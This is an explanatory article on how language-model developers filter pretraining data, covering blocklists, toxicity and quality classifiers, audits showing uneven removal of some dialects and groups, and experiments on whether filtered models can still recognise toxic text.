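# Filtered and restricted training data, and how language models handle unfamiliar or contrarian views

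## What does it mean to restrict training data, and what could a model lose by it?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text. Its developers collect a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, and adjust the model until it predicts that writing well. Restricting the training data means deliberately leaving out some of the available writing. Developers do this to keep abuse, pornography or dangerous instructions out of the model's output, to improve its prose, to comply with copyright law or, under some governments, to satisfy a censor. Critics say this makes the model narrow. They expect it to misread an idea that the developers removed, or to have nothing to say about it, when a user brings it up.

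### From web pages to an assistant

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model works through the collection giving a probability to every token that might come next. Its average error is the loss. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that did in fact follow. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token to which it gave one in a hundred adds 4.6. Lower is better. Researchers can also work out the loss on one kind of text alone, and Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, use the loss on medical articles as a stand-in for medical ability. It is a rough stand-in. A model might do badly on a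 Victorian medical pamphlet because of the old drug names and the long sentences, and still have a fair grasp of what the pamphlet claims.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns this into an assistant by training it further on sample answers, on people's preferences between answers, and on requests that it should refuse. Rathi and Radford hold that pretraining supplies abilities more or less indiscriminately and that post-training only draws them out in a usable form. If they are right, a gap left by pretraining is hard to fill later. Post-training can also create gaps, because a model may learn a subject thoroughly and then learn to decline to discuss it.

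A trained model can also use material that it never learned. If a user pastes an article into the prompt, the model can draw on it for as long as it stays there, without the model being changed. This is called in-context use, and filters on the training data don't affect the text that users supply this way.

### Ways of narrowing the text

No developer trains on everything, so the dispute is over which criteria to use for selection. Common Crawl, the web archive from which many training sets start, holds around 250 billion pages and grows by three to five billion a month, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024). The survey divides every selection method into two parts: a function that scores each document and a rule that turns the score into a decision.

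The crudest way to score a document is to check it against a keyword blocklist. C4, a widely used English web corpus, excluded every page that contained any word from a public list of obscenities. Albalak and colleagues report the criticism that such lists also remove legal and medical writing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a more careful blocklist to try to keep a model ignorant of biology that might help someone build a weapon. It flagged a document only if it contained two listed terms, which cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents. In the two-stage version of the filter, a second program then judged the flagged documents by their content.

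That second program is a classifier, a model (usually a small one) that learns from labelled examples to estimate how likely a document is to belong to some category. The developer must then pick a threshold score above which documents are removed. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2024) tried five thresholds, from 0.95 down to 0.3, using Perspective API, a toxicity classifier trained on comments from online forums. A threshold of 0.95 removes only the documents with the highest toxicity scores, while 0.3 also removes many with middling scores, which may or may not be toxic. No setting is neutral, because a threshold that catches more unwanted text also catches more of the harmless text that resembles it. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, treat the threshold as a way to trade off safety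 against usefulness, and note that general scientific knowledge serves honest and malicious users alike.

Most filters accept or reject whole documents, so a history of London drains with two bad sentences is either kept in full or discarded. Rathi and Radford instead filter single tokens in one of two ways. They either leave the unwanted tokens in the context but don't train the model to predict them, or replace them with a blank placeholder and keep the surrounding text.

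Quality filters aim to keep text that resembles a reference collection, often Wikipedia and books. One method is to train a classifier to tell the collection from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages that resemble the collection. Another is to train a small language model on the collection and drop the paragraphs it predicts badly. Both methods remove text that doesn't look like an encyclopedia or an edited book, which excludes more of some groups' writing than others', even though the filters aren't designed to remove opinions. Some developers make the selection partly random, as the team behind GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, did so that a few low-scoring pages got through.

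To build a restricted corpus, a developer sets a rule for what may come in, rather than taking things out of a broad collection. The rule may be a cutoff date. Longpre and colleagues built four versions of C4 by dropping everything collected after 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022, and a stricter rule could admit only books printed before a given year. Another rule may admit only works that are out of copyright or whose owners permit reuse. A publisher or a government may also decide what gets in. These rules leave different kinds of gaps. A corpus that ends in 1900 contains nothing about antibiotics. A censored corpus may contain thousands of pages about a banned movement, all of them hostile, and a model trained on it would get plenty of facts about the movement but no example of a member arguing for it.

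### Unfamiliar is not the same as unpopular

Text is out-of-distribution for a model when it is unlike the training text in topic, style, period or viewpoint. The term comes from treating a training set as a distribution, a spread of examples over all possible texts. Albalak and colleagues describe the usual expectation that a model will generally do well on new text similar to densely clustered training examples and may do poorly on other text. Whether a text is out-of-distribution depends on the training set. A sanitary report of 1845 is far out-of-distribution for a model trained on recent web pages, but ordinary for one trained on Victorian books.

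A contrarian view is one that most of the relevant public, or most of the relevant experts, reject. It can be true or false. In the early 1850s, most experts accepted the miasma theory, which held that diseases such as cholera came from foul air given off by rotting matter. The London physician John Snow argued instead that cholera spread through drinking water, and he was right. A filter for medical misinformation, had one existed then, would probably have removed his writing. Medicine abandoned the miasma theory in favour of germ theory in the later nineteenth century, so anyone who defends it today is a contrarian and wrong. Other contrarian views, such as the belief that it is wrong to have children, are matters of value that experiments cannot settle.

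A minority position is one that few people hold, or that belongs mainly to a small group, whether or not it contradicts a consensus. For example, a small church's rules for its day of rest are a minority position, even though most people outside the church have no opinion on them.

Contrarian views and unfamiliar material overlap less than one might think. The claim that the earth is flat is highly contrarian, but a model trained on the open web has seen many statements of it and many replies. The minutes of a village council in a rarely written dialect may be uncontroversial and still be very different from the training text. To find out how a model handles contrarian views, one therefore has to ask separately how much text about the view was in its training data and whether any of that text came from people who believed it.

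### Two opposed hypotheses

The strongest version of the worry is that a model cannot understand or answer what was never in its training text. On this view, a model has no experience except its text, and post-training can only draw out what pretraining put in, so developers who remove a subject also remove the concepts the model needs to notice it, judge it and respond to it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) write that removing toxic text keeps the model from "building a complete representation of the world". In the mechanism they propose, a network has to store more concepts than it has separate places for, so concepts share room, and one that appears rarely in training may be blurred into more common ones. Trying to steer the model away from that concept later would then disturb the others too.

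*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument by comparing training to the classroom. Children learn to deal with violence and injustice when adults introduce these subjects in context, rather than by never hearing of them. The paper says that "safety is not about censorship" and argues that a model that has never seen unsafe text has had no chance to learn how to respond to it. The paper is about harmful text, but its reasoning also applies fairly well to unpopular opinions.

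The opposite view has two independent parts. The first is that models generalise from what remains. A person can see that a bad argument's conclusion does not follow without having studied that argument, and a model that has learned from a vast amount of other reasoning may be able to do the same. Filters also miss some of the material they are meant to remove. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from the occasional French phrase in English pages. Some tasks also require very little knowledge. To decline a question about a removed subject, a model may only have to detect that the question is unlike anything it learned, which is much easier than understanding it.

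The second part of the view is that some ignorance is desirable. Removing what a model has learned is very hard, and O'Brien and colleagues reason that an attacker will have far more trouble extracting dangerous knowledge if the model never learned it. Anthropic and other laboratories have filtered training text for this reason. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that a company running its model on its own servers could let only trusted users connect it to a database on the sensitive subject. This works only if the model can reason well from documents on a subject it was never taught, so it depends on the first part of the view.

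O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish knowledge, which is precise facts that come from a small share of documents, from propensities, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way, such as being rude or going along with harmful requests. They speculate that the idea that a model must understand bad text in order to resist it may hold for propensities but not for knowledge. The distinction is useful here mainly as a reason not to apply a result about insults to virology, or the reverse. It is not obvious which category a contrarian opinion belongs to. The miasma theory is a body of facts about what certain people believed, but arguing for it on request is a behaviour.

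### Four losses and how to detect them

Suppose a developer decides that the miasma theory is medical misinformation and removes every document that sets it out. To learn what the model lost, the developer has to compare it with a second model that is identical except that its training text still includes those documents. Both models also have to train on the same amount of text, or a difference between them might only reflect that one had less to learn from. Chen and colleagues matched the amounts by drawing their filtered set from a larger pool, and O'Brien and colleagues did so by training the filtered model on a little of its text twice.

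The most obvious loss is factual knowledge. For example, the filtered model may be unable to recall the statistician William Farr's finding that cholera deaths fell as height above the Thames rose, which believers in miasma took as support. A closed-book test, which gives both models questions without accompanying material, detects this loss. Multiple-choice tests need careful design because the options can give away the answer. On one four-option biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, against 25% for blind guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. For another version of the test, they had the model rate each answer without showing it the others.

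Recognition needs a separate test. Someone might show the model a page from an 1840s report about the "effluvia" of a churchyard and ask what kind of theory the writer holds. A model that fails the question about Farr could still pass this one, because the passage supplies the clues. Researchers test recognition with a set of labelled passages for the model to sort, and the difficulty depends on how similar the categories are. It is easy to tell medical writing from cookery but harder to tell miasma theory from the older doctrine of the four humours. Researchers can ask the model in words, or they can fit a simple classifier, known as a probe, to the numbers inside the model while it processes the passage. A successful probe shows that the distinction is present inside the model, though the model may not use it when it answers.

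A model could also be given a whole chapter by a believer in the theory and asked what the theory predicts for a town that drains its marsh but keeps drinking from a fouled well. The chapter never mentions such a town. To answer correctly that cholera should decline under the theory, the model must follow a theory it hasn't encountered elsewhere, and perhaps set aside what it has learned about germs. This is in-context use, and it is tested open-book, by asking the same questions with and without the source text. Many open-book tests are less demanding. O'Brien and colleagues wrote theirs so that a layman with the abstract would find the questions trivial, which suited their purpose of learning whether an attacker could feed the model dangerous papers. Such a test measures whether a model can find an answer in the text more than whether it can reason with an unfamiliar idea.

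A model that lacks only the facts can look them up with a search engine. Searching helps little if the model cannot reason from the results, and a model that fails to recognise the subject may not search at all.

The last skill to test is arguing a side. The tester asks the model for the best case that a competent physician of 1850 could have made for miasma, and readers who know the period compare the result with what such physicians wrote. They should look for outright refusals, essays that concede everything in the second paragraph, and weak versions of the theory that only its opponents ever described. The cause of a poor essay is hard to tell from the essay alone, because a model that cannot make the case and a model that will not make it can produce much the same page. Two further trials help to tell them apart. The first is to repeat the request with a few genuine pamphlets in the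 prompt. If the essay becomes good, the model lacked material. If the assistant still declines, the more likely cause is post-training. The second trial checks this by giving the base model, which has had no training in refusal, the opening lines of a pamphlet to continue.

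## Whose writing and which views do filters remove?

### How an accurate classifier can remove mostly harmless text

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 documents, 10,000 of them harmful, and a classifier that catches 90% of the harmful documents (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The classifier removes 9,000 harmful documents and 49,500 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that are harmful, is only about 15% (9,000 out of 58,500). Harmless documents outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so even a low error rate on them produces many mistakes. A classifier with the same recall that wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless documents would still remove 9,900 of them, more than the 9,000 harmful documents it caught.

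This trade-off may still be worthwhile, because filtering cuts the harmful share of the corpus from 1% to about 0.1%. If the filter's mistakes are spread evenly across the corpus, the 940,500 harmless documents that remain cover much the same subjects and voices, and a model trained on them would probably miss very little.

Mistakes do more damage when they affect one group more than others. Suppose 20,000 of the harmless documents come from a group whose slang the classifier tends to mistake for abuse. It flags 40% of that group's documents and 5% of everyone else's. The group loses 8,000 documents, and its share of the corpus falls from 2% to about 1.3%. The overall false-alarm rate rises only from 5% to 5.7%, so a developer who checked that figure alone would hardly notice the problem.

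The same calculation applies to opinions. If supporters and critics of a view start with equal numbers of pages, and the classifier flags 40% of the supporters' pages and 5% of the critics', filtering leaves 60 supporting pages for every 95 critical ones.

### An audit of seven systems

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) looked for uneven errors in systems that developers use. They took 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl, picked out sentences that mention a gender or a person's region of origin, and ran seven systems on them.

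Four of the systems are pretraining filters. Two of these are word lists. The Shutterstock list contains mostly sexual words, and C4's blocklist is based on it. Hatebase contains slurs. The other two filters are classifiers. One comes with Dolma, an open training corpus. The other, HateBERT, is a language model that its developers trained further on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. The remaining three systems are Llama Guard 3 from Meta, MD-Judge from an academic safety benchmark, and Qwen3Guard from Alibaba. These are guardrails, models that check the inputs and outputs of a finished assistant and block what they judge unsafe. A guardrail affects the training text only if a developer also uses it to clean the corpus.

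The table gives the percentage of sentences that each system flagged, according to whom the sentence mentions.

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women | Central Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list (filter) | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| Hatebase list (filter) | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Dolma classifier (filter) | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
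| HateBERT (filter) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 (guardrail) | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

The paper concludes that both filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups, which is too broad a claim for the filters. Only the Shutterstock list flags transgender mentions markedly more often than cisgender ones. Hatebase flags them less often, and the two classifiers flag both at similar rates. The guardrails do show the pattern, but they also tend to agree with the Shutterstock list more than with any other filter, so sexual vocabulary may explain much of the finding. On the open web, sentences about women and transgender people appear near sexual words more often than sentences about men do, partly because of pornography. Flagging sexual words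 also catches some innocent writing. The human readers would have kept one flagged sentence, which comes from a film review that describes a lesbian character and a drag queen.

According to the paper's method section, the rates cover only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. The 76.8% figure is therefore the share of flagged sentences about transgender people that the list flagged. It doesn't show how often sentences about transgender people get flagged by any filter, or mean that the list removes three quarters of such sentences from the web. The method section may also describe the set incorrectly. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%. For cisgender mentions they add up to 77%, so at least a fifth of those sentences had no flag. The figures are safer for comparing groups than for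 estimating how much text the filters remove.

In an earlier benchmark, *What Are They Filtering Out?*, two members of the same team, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), measured losses in ordinary text. They matched the names in five samples of Common Crawl to a database of 10.8 million people and counted how much of the text about them seven filters would remove. The Shutterstock list removed between 1.6% and 4.2%, depending on the group. Three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1%, while two quality filters removed between 11% and 45%.

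The word list removed 4.2% of the text about Western women and 2.3% of the text about Western men, which supports Stranisci and Hardmeier's conclusion that women lose the most. But the quality filters removed far more text overall, and a larger share of the text about men. The one that favours pages like those popular on Reddit removed 45% of the text about Western men and 33% of the text about Western women. Applying both kinds of filter would probably increase women's share of the corpus. The benchmark covers only people prominent enough to appear in the database, so it doesn't measure what happens to text about ordinary people.

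### Are the Central American rates real?

The suspiciously high flag rate of 99.3% for Central America is based on more than 400 sentences. The appendix doesn't give the region's count, only a minimum of 50 sentences for any region in the analysis, but the count can be estimated from the table. Hatebase flagged 0.2% of the Central American sentences, and with 400 or fewer sentences, even one flagged sentence would round to 0.3% or more.

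A single ambiguous word, or many copies of one page, could still explain the rate. The paper doesn't list the words that triggered the flags or mention removing duplicates, and a rate this close to 100% suggests text of one kind. Pornographic and escort sites often sort women by nationality, which would explain why a list of sexual words flags nearly everything while the slur list flags almost nothing. It would also fit the sexual-word list's high rates for Eastern Asia (82%) and Eastern Europe (76%), compared with 46% for Western Europe. Until someone publishes the sentences, the figure is weak evidence that filters remove ordinary writing about Honduras or Guatemala.

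### What the human readers would have kept

Two undergraduate linguistics students, interns with the team, read 500 of the sentences. For each one, they said whether they would remove it and what harm might follow from keeping it and from removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged.

The students gave the same answer 85% of the time, which sounds better than it is. Since both usually answered "keep", they would have agreed often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

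κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The paper reports a kappa of 0.46. Given the raw agreement of 85%, this implies a chance agreement of about 72%, since (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.46. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so the students shared a rough standard but differed on many hard cases. Stranisci and colleagues call the exercise a first pass.

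The team also deliberately picked many sentences that filters and guardrails classified differently, and in such cases at least one system is likely to be wrong. The students might well have agreed with the filters more often on a random sample of flagged text.

Judging single sentences also ignores the rest of the page. A blocklist like C4's removes a whole page for one word, so a developer can lose thousands of good words because of one harmless sentence. A sentence that looks harmless alone may also come from a page not worth keeping. In their notes, the students favoured keeping a sentence advertising call girls in Hyderabad, on the ground that sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented, but many developers would willingly drop the whole page.

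The students' reasons are perhaps more useful than the percentages. They marked 76 sentences to keep because they contained practical information. One of these described how a doctor examines a wart, and the Dolma classifier was the only filter that had flagged it. The students marked 54 sentences to keep because they expressed a political viewpoint, and 17 to remove because they were politically slanted. In one of the 54, the writer accuses the Democratic Party of letting in foreigners under the guise of asylum to gain voters. A student worried that removing it would mean a "loss of some political points of view".

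All three guardrails flagged that sentence, but none of the four pretraining filters did. The paper warns that models trained without such opinions would lose the ability to represent them, but these filters would have left this one in the training text. The warning applies more to developers who use a guardrail to clean a corpus. Politically sensitive topics accounted for 22.8% of Qwen3Guard's "unsafe" or "controversial" verdicts on sentences that no filter flagged.

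### What earlier audits found

Complaints about C4's blocklist go back to Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. They rebuilt the corpus with and without the list, which was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million (about 8%), and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (21%). The removed documents were on average about three times as long as those that stayed, as one would expect when a single word can remove a document, since a long legal judgment is more likely to contain the word "sex" than a short product description.

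Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. The researchers also read a small sample of removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged most of these to be sexual or offensive, but 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be inoffensive. The inoffensive documents concerned matters such as same-sex marriage.

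Their best-known figures concern dialect. A statistical model trained on tweets from places of known ethnic make-up labelled each document by variety of English. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned, compared with 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned. The 42% figure is close to the 40% flagging rate in the invented example.

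The labels are less reliable than the figures suggest. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of African American Language to read texts that the same model had picked out of C4. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts where the model was barely confident, but in only 23% of those where it was most confident. Many of the texts were lists of search terms or the names of rappers. The 42% therefore covers a mixture of dialect writing, song lyrics and web clutter.

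Even so, Deas and colleagues found that the blocklist reduced the frequency of every grammatical feature of the dialect that they traced, including the habitual "be" in "he be driving". Most of the 16 newer filters they tested were also more likely to keep White Mainstream English than the dialect. They found the dialect in 0.007% of documents in RedPajama, an open corpus, and in 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages. Loosening the filters would also bring back some text that speakers of the dialect don't want. The readers judged that more than a quarter of the dialect texts in C4 might be inappropriate for a model to imitate, and some of them came from companies' social media accounts.

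In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter, which used Wikipedia, books and popular web pages as its examples of high-quality text. They ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated places scored higher. Each effect was small. Average scores were one percentage point higher where local house prices were twice as high, and all the school and neighbourhood measures together explained about 14% of the variation between schools.

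Subject and style mattered more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9.

Gururangan and colleagues also tried the filter on professional news, and found no significant difference in its scores for 9,900 articles from outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets they rate as unreliable. This is probably the most relevant result for contrarian views. The filter favors the impersonal prose of newspapers and reference works, and whether the claims are true hardly affects the score. It passes a false theory about vaccines if the author writes like a journalist, and may reject a nurse's true account of a hospital ward because she writes as she speaks.

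Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, extended the inquiry to 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. They ran ten filters, some to assess quality and some to identify English. Contrary to their expectation, nearly all the filters favoured individuals over organisations. For example, a common set of rules on length and repetition removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'. Company sites often consist of short product listings, which the rules classify as low quality.

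The language checks removed pages associated with some regions more often than others. One check was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe, even though all the pages had already passed another test for English. Some of the removed pages had the same text in two languages, and others were in English but full of names the program didn't recognise.

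Lucy and colleagues' lists of occupations and roles offer some evidence about belief, though they did not set out to study it. The rules on length and repetition removed only 16% of the pages by self-described atheists, one of the lowest rates for any role. A language check that kept the highest-scoring tenth of all pages kept about 32% of those by self-described Christians. The filters probably keep more of both groups' pages because they contain long stretches of ordinary prose. Lucy and colleagues also point out that removal isn't always a loss to the writer, since some people would prefer that companies not train models on their work.

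### Separating a harmful purpose from a harmful subject

The audits make a stronger case against crude filters than against filtering itself. *Towards Safer Pretraining*, by Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), argues for removing harmful text more precisely. They wrote a detailed prompt for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and had it label three million web pages. It labelled 4.1% of the pages from Common Crawl as toxic, more than half of them for sexual content. They also gave six base models the openings of web texts to continue. When the opening was harmless, the continuation was still toxic about 10% of the time. GPT-4o also labelled 2.1% of the pages in C4 as toxic, even though C4 had already been filtered with the blocklist. The list therefore misses a good deal of the text it was meant to remove, while also removing medical and legal writing.

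They propose sorting pages by purpose as well as subject. A page is "topical" if it discusses a harmful subject neutrally or critically, and "toxic" if it promotes the harm. A keyword filter may treat a guide to preventing suicide the same as a page that romanticises suicide, but this method keeps the guide as topical and removes the other page as toxic.

The same labels are somewhat reassuring for developers who already filter. Topical pages make up 3.4% of Common Crawl but 6.8% of C4 and 10.6% of FineWeb, another filtered corpus, largely because the filters removed shopping sites and kept news and health pages. The number of topical pages may still have fallen, since Dodge and colleagues found that C4's cleaning reduced the English documents from 1.1 billion to 365 million. But text about extremism and drug abuse would make up a larger share of the training data for a model trained on C4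 than for one trained on the raw crawl.

The harder question is whether a program can judge purpose. Labelling trillions of tokens with GPT-4o is too expensive, so Mendu and colleagues trained a small classifier, HarmFormer, to copy its labels. They report its quality as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

HarmFormer scores 0.91 on toxic sexual content, 0.61 on ideological harm and 0.51 on hate and violence, where 1 is perfect. Ideological harm covers conspiracy theories, health disinformation and political radicalisation, so the classifier is weakest near contested opinions. On ideological harm, over a third of the pages it flags are false alarms (precision 0.64), and it misses more than 40% of the pages it should catch (recall 0.57). Many of its mistakes involve pages that merely report what a hateful person said.

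These scores probably overstate HarmFormer's accuracy. The test compares its output with GPT-4o's labels, but the GPT-4o prompt caught only 57% of the ideological harm that human experts identified. The test set also has a smaller proportion of safe pages than the web does, which raises precision for the reason given in the invented example. A real crawl has proportionally more harmless pages to misjudge, so false alarms would make up a larger share of what HarmFormer removes.

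Even a perfect version of this filter would leave contrarian views underrepresented. Mendu and colleagues' example of a topical page under ideological harm is a BBC article on why some people believe the earth is flat. Their toxic category includes "pseudoscientific indoctrination", and a page by a believer would probably fall there. The filtered corpus would still contain explanations of the belief and descriptions of the believers, but fewer of the believers' own arguments. That loss may be acceptable for health disinformation. It is more serious where the experts turn out to be wrong, or where the dispute is about values and one side's sincere advocacy looks like radicalisation to the other.

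### From missing text to missing ability

None of these audits included training a language model on the filtered text. Dodge and colleagues write that models will perform poorly on text from and about minorities as a "direct consequence" of its removal, but they did not test this claim. Stranisci and colleagues expect the loss of sentences like the one about warts to weaken a model's medical knowledge, and cite Rathi and Radford in support. But Rathi and Radford tried to remove the whole field of medicine, while a toxicity classifier that removes an occasional page on skin complaints leaves most of it in place.

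A removal rate can overstate a filter's effect on the model. Deas and colleagues report that the blocklist removed about 37% of the pages in C4 that the dialect model labels African American Language, leaving 280,604. Whether a model can learn the dialect depends more on the number and naturalness of the remaining pages than on the share removed. A view can also remain in the data after a filter removes its supporters' pages, because opponents quote it.

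The rate can also understate the effect, because most audits test one filter at a time, while developers usually run several in a row. A group that lost 30% of its pages at each of three stages would keep only 34% of them. Outsiders can rarely check this combined loss for commercial models. In their survey of 55 technical reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of filtering for harm in those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, among others.

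The audits also reveal little about how filters treat opinions. They sort text by dialect, region, occupation or the gender of the people it mentions, and Stranisci and colleagues leave religion and political belief for later work. An audit of opinions would need pages labelled by the position they defend, with similar prose on each side, because otherwise a filter that favours newspaper style could appear politically biased. Such an audit would still only count pages, and researchers would have to train a model on the filtered text to find out what it can no longer do.

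## Can a model recognise toxic text if it was trained on little of it?

According to the exposure argument, a model must have seen something before it can refuse, classify or rebut it. The argument rests on pretraining, which favours any distinction that helps a model predict the next token. If one page in five is abusive, a model predicts better when it detects early that a page is turning abusive, because abusive pages tend to use different words. If only one page in ten thousand is abusive, detecting abuse hardly lowers the loss, so the model may not learn to distinguish clearly between abuse, heated argument and dark humour. A developer who later wants the model to moderate a forum or refuse requests for abuse has to teach that distinction from a much smaller set of examples.

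The argument depends on how much toxic text a model needs to see. A little might be enough, or later training might make up for the lack of it. Maini and colleagues rely on a version of the argument for their safety training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studies how text about AI systems affects a model's behaviour, cites them for the claim that toxic text in pretraining leads to safer models. Rathi and Radford's results on medical text suggest otherwise. For toxic text itself, the most direct evidence comes from training models from scratch on different amounts of it.

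### Twenty-eight models and their filters

Longpre and colleagues released the first systematic study of the question in 2023. They trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), and varied the age, sources or filtering of the text. Besides the five toxicity thresholds described earlier, they tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic pages, the 8% of C4 with toxicity scores below 0.06. They also filtered for quality at four thresholds, using a classifier that Google had used to favour pages resembling Wikipedia and books.

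The researchers tested recognition by training each finished model further on labelled examples and then having it classify new ones. The four tests drew on three collections. Social Bias Frames contains posts that imply offensive stereotypes. ToxiGen contains statements about minority groups that are often hateful without using rude words. DynaHate, which supplied two of the tests, contains examples that people wrote to fool a classifier. The score is the chance, in per cent, that a model rates a random toxic text above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50.

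To measure toxic output, they had each model continue each web prompt 25 times and counted how often at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more on Perspective API. To measure general ability, they trained the models to answer questions and tested them on about 30 sets of questions. The table shows the results for C4. The changes in identification and question answering are averages, measured against the model trained on unfiltered text.

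| Pages removed | Pages kept | Toxicity identification | Question answering | Harmless prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.06 (inverse) | 92% | +1.4% | +1.7% | 49.6% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 41.8% |
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | −0.7% | +0.2% | 41.9% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −0.7% | 40.3% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −1.2% | 34.8% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −2.0% | 30.0% |
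| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −2.7% | 19.8% |

The strictest filter more than halved toxic output on harmless prompts and lowered the identification score by about a twentieth. The filtered model could still recognise most toxic text. Most of the drop came from DynaHate, whose examples were designed to be hard. The filtered model did worst there, with scores falling from 89.0 to 82.1 in one round and from 84.2 to 75.6 in the other. On ToxiGen, the score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2.

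The smaller differences are somewhat uncertain because Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once. They report scores for unfiltered C4 in two comparisons, and these differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test even though the training text was the same. But the averages over the four tests are close (88.9 and 88.8), and toxicity identification also fell steadily as they filtered the Pile, a second corpus, more strictly. The loss from mild filtering is therefore probably real but small.

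### Was it the toxic text or just less text?

Filtering out toxic pages also shrinks the corpus, and Longpre and colleagues concede that this may explain the fall in question answering. It is a weaker explanation for the fall in toxicity identification, because their strictest quality filter removed 54% of C4, more than any of the toxicity filters did, yet identification rose by 1.8%. (One caption in the paper contradicts this, but the numbers and the main text support it.) On the Pile, removing all the code and mathematics cut 19% of the text and left identification about the same. A toxicity filter that removed the same share lowered it by 1.6%, and removing only the books, 7% of the text, lowered it by 1.3%.

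Books also help explain why the quality filters made the models more toxic, with harmless prompts leading to a toxic continuation 44% to 46% of the time. Edited books score high for quality, but they contain more profanity and sex than the other sources in the Pile. A developer who filters for quality alone may therefore unintentionally increase the share of toxic text in the training data.

For models that will moderate content, Longpre and colleagues recommend the inverse filter, which had the best identification scores of the toxicity filters. But removing the 8% of pages with the lowest toxicity scores raises the share of toxic text by only about a twelfth, for example from 5% to 5.4%. That seems too little to explain why toxic continuations rose from 42% to 50%. The removed pages also tended to be of low quality, so the inverse filter may have worked partly as a quality filter.

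*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports a more direct control, on a much smaller corpus in which 3.4% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences slightly lowered the models' general performance, and removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered it by the same amount. Only removing the toxic or hateful sentences greatly reduced the models' measured bias. This supports the view that having less training data explains some of the damage to general ability, but the experiment did not test whether the models could recognise toxic text.

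After pretraining, Longpre and colleagues trained each model on labelled examples for 10,000 steps, with 128 texts per step, but the models pretrained on heavily filtered text were still worse at recognising toxic text. Their experiments on the age of the text gave a similar result. In five tasks, such as naming the newspaper that published an article, models lost an average of 0.4 points for each year between their pretraining text and the test, even after training on examples from the same year as the test. The loss appeared whether the pretraining text was older or newer than the test.

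### Predicting toxic text and recognising it

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind took one measurement of recognition. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on versions of C4. Their strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents, and it raised the loss on pages with toxicity scores of 0.5 or more from 2.62 to 3.52. On those pages, the filtered model gave the correct next token, on a geometric average, about 40% of the probability that the unfiltered model gave it. On the mildest pages, the loss rose only from 2.30 to 2.47.

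Welbl's team also trained an unfiltered model of 417 million parameters. It did worse than the large filtered model on mild pages (a loss of 2.55) but much better on toxic ones (a loss of 2.91). So the filter made the large model especially weak on toxic text, beyond any general weakening.

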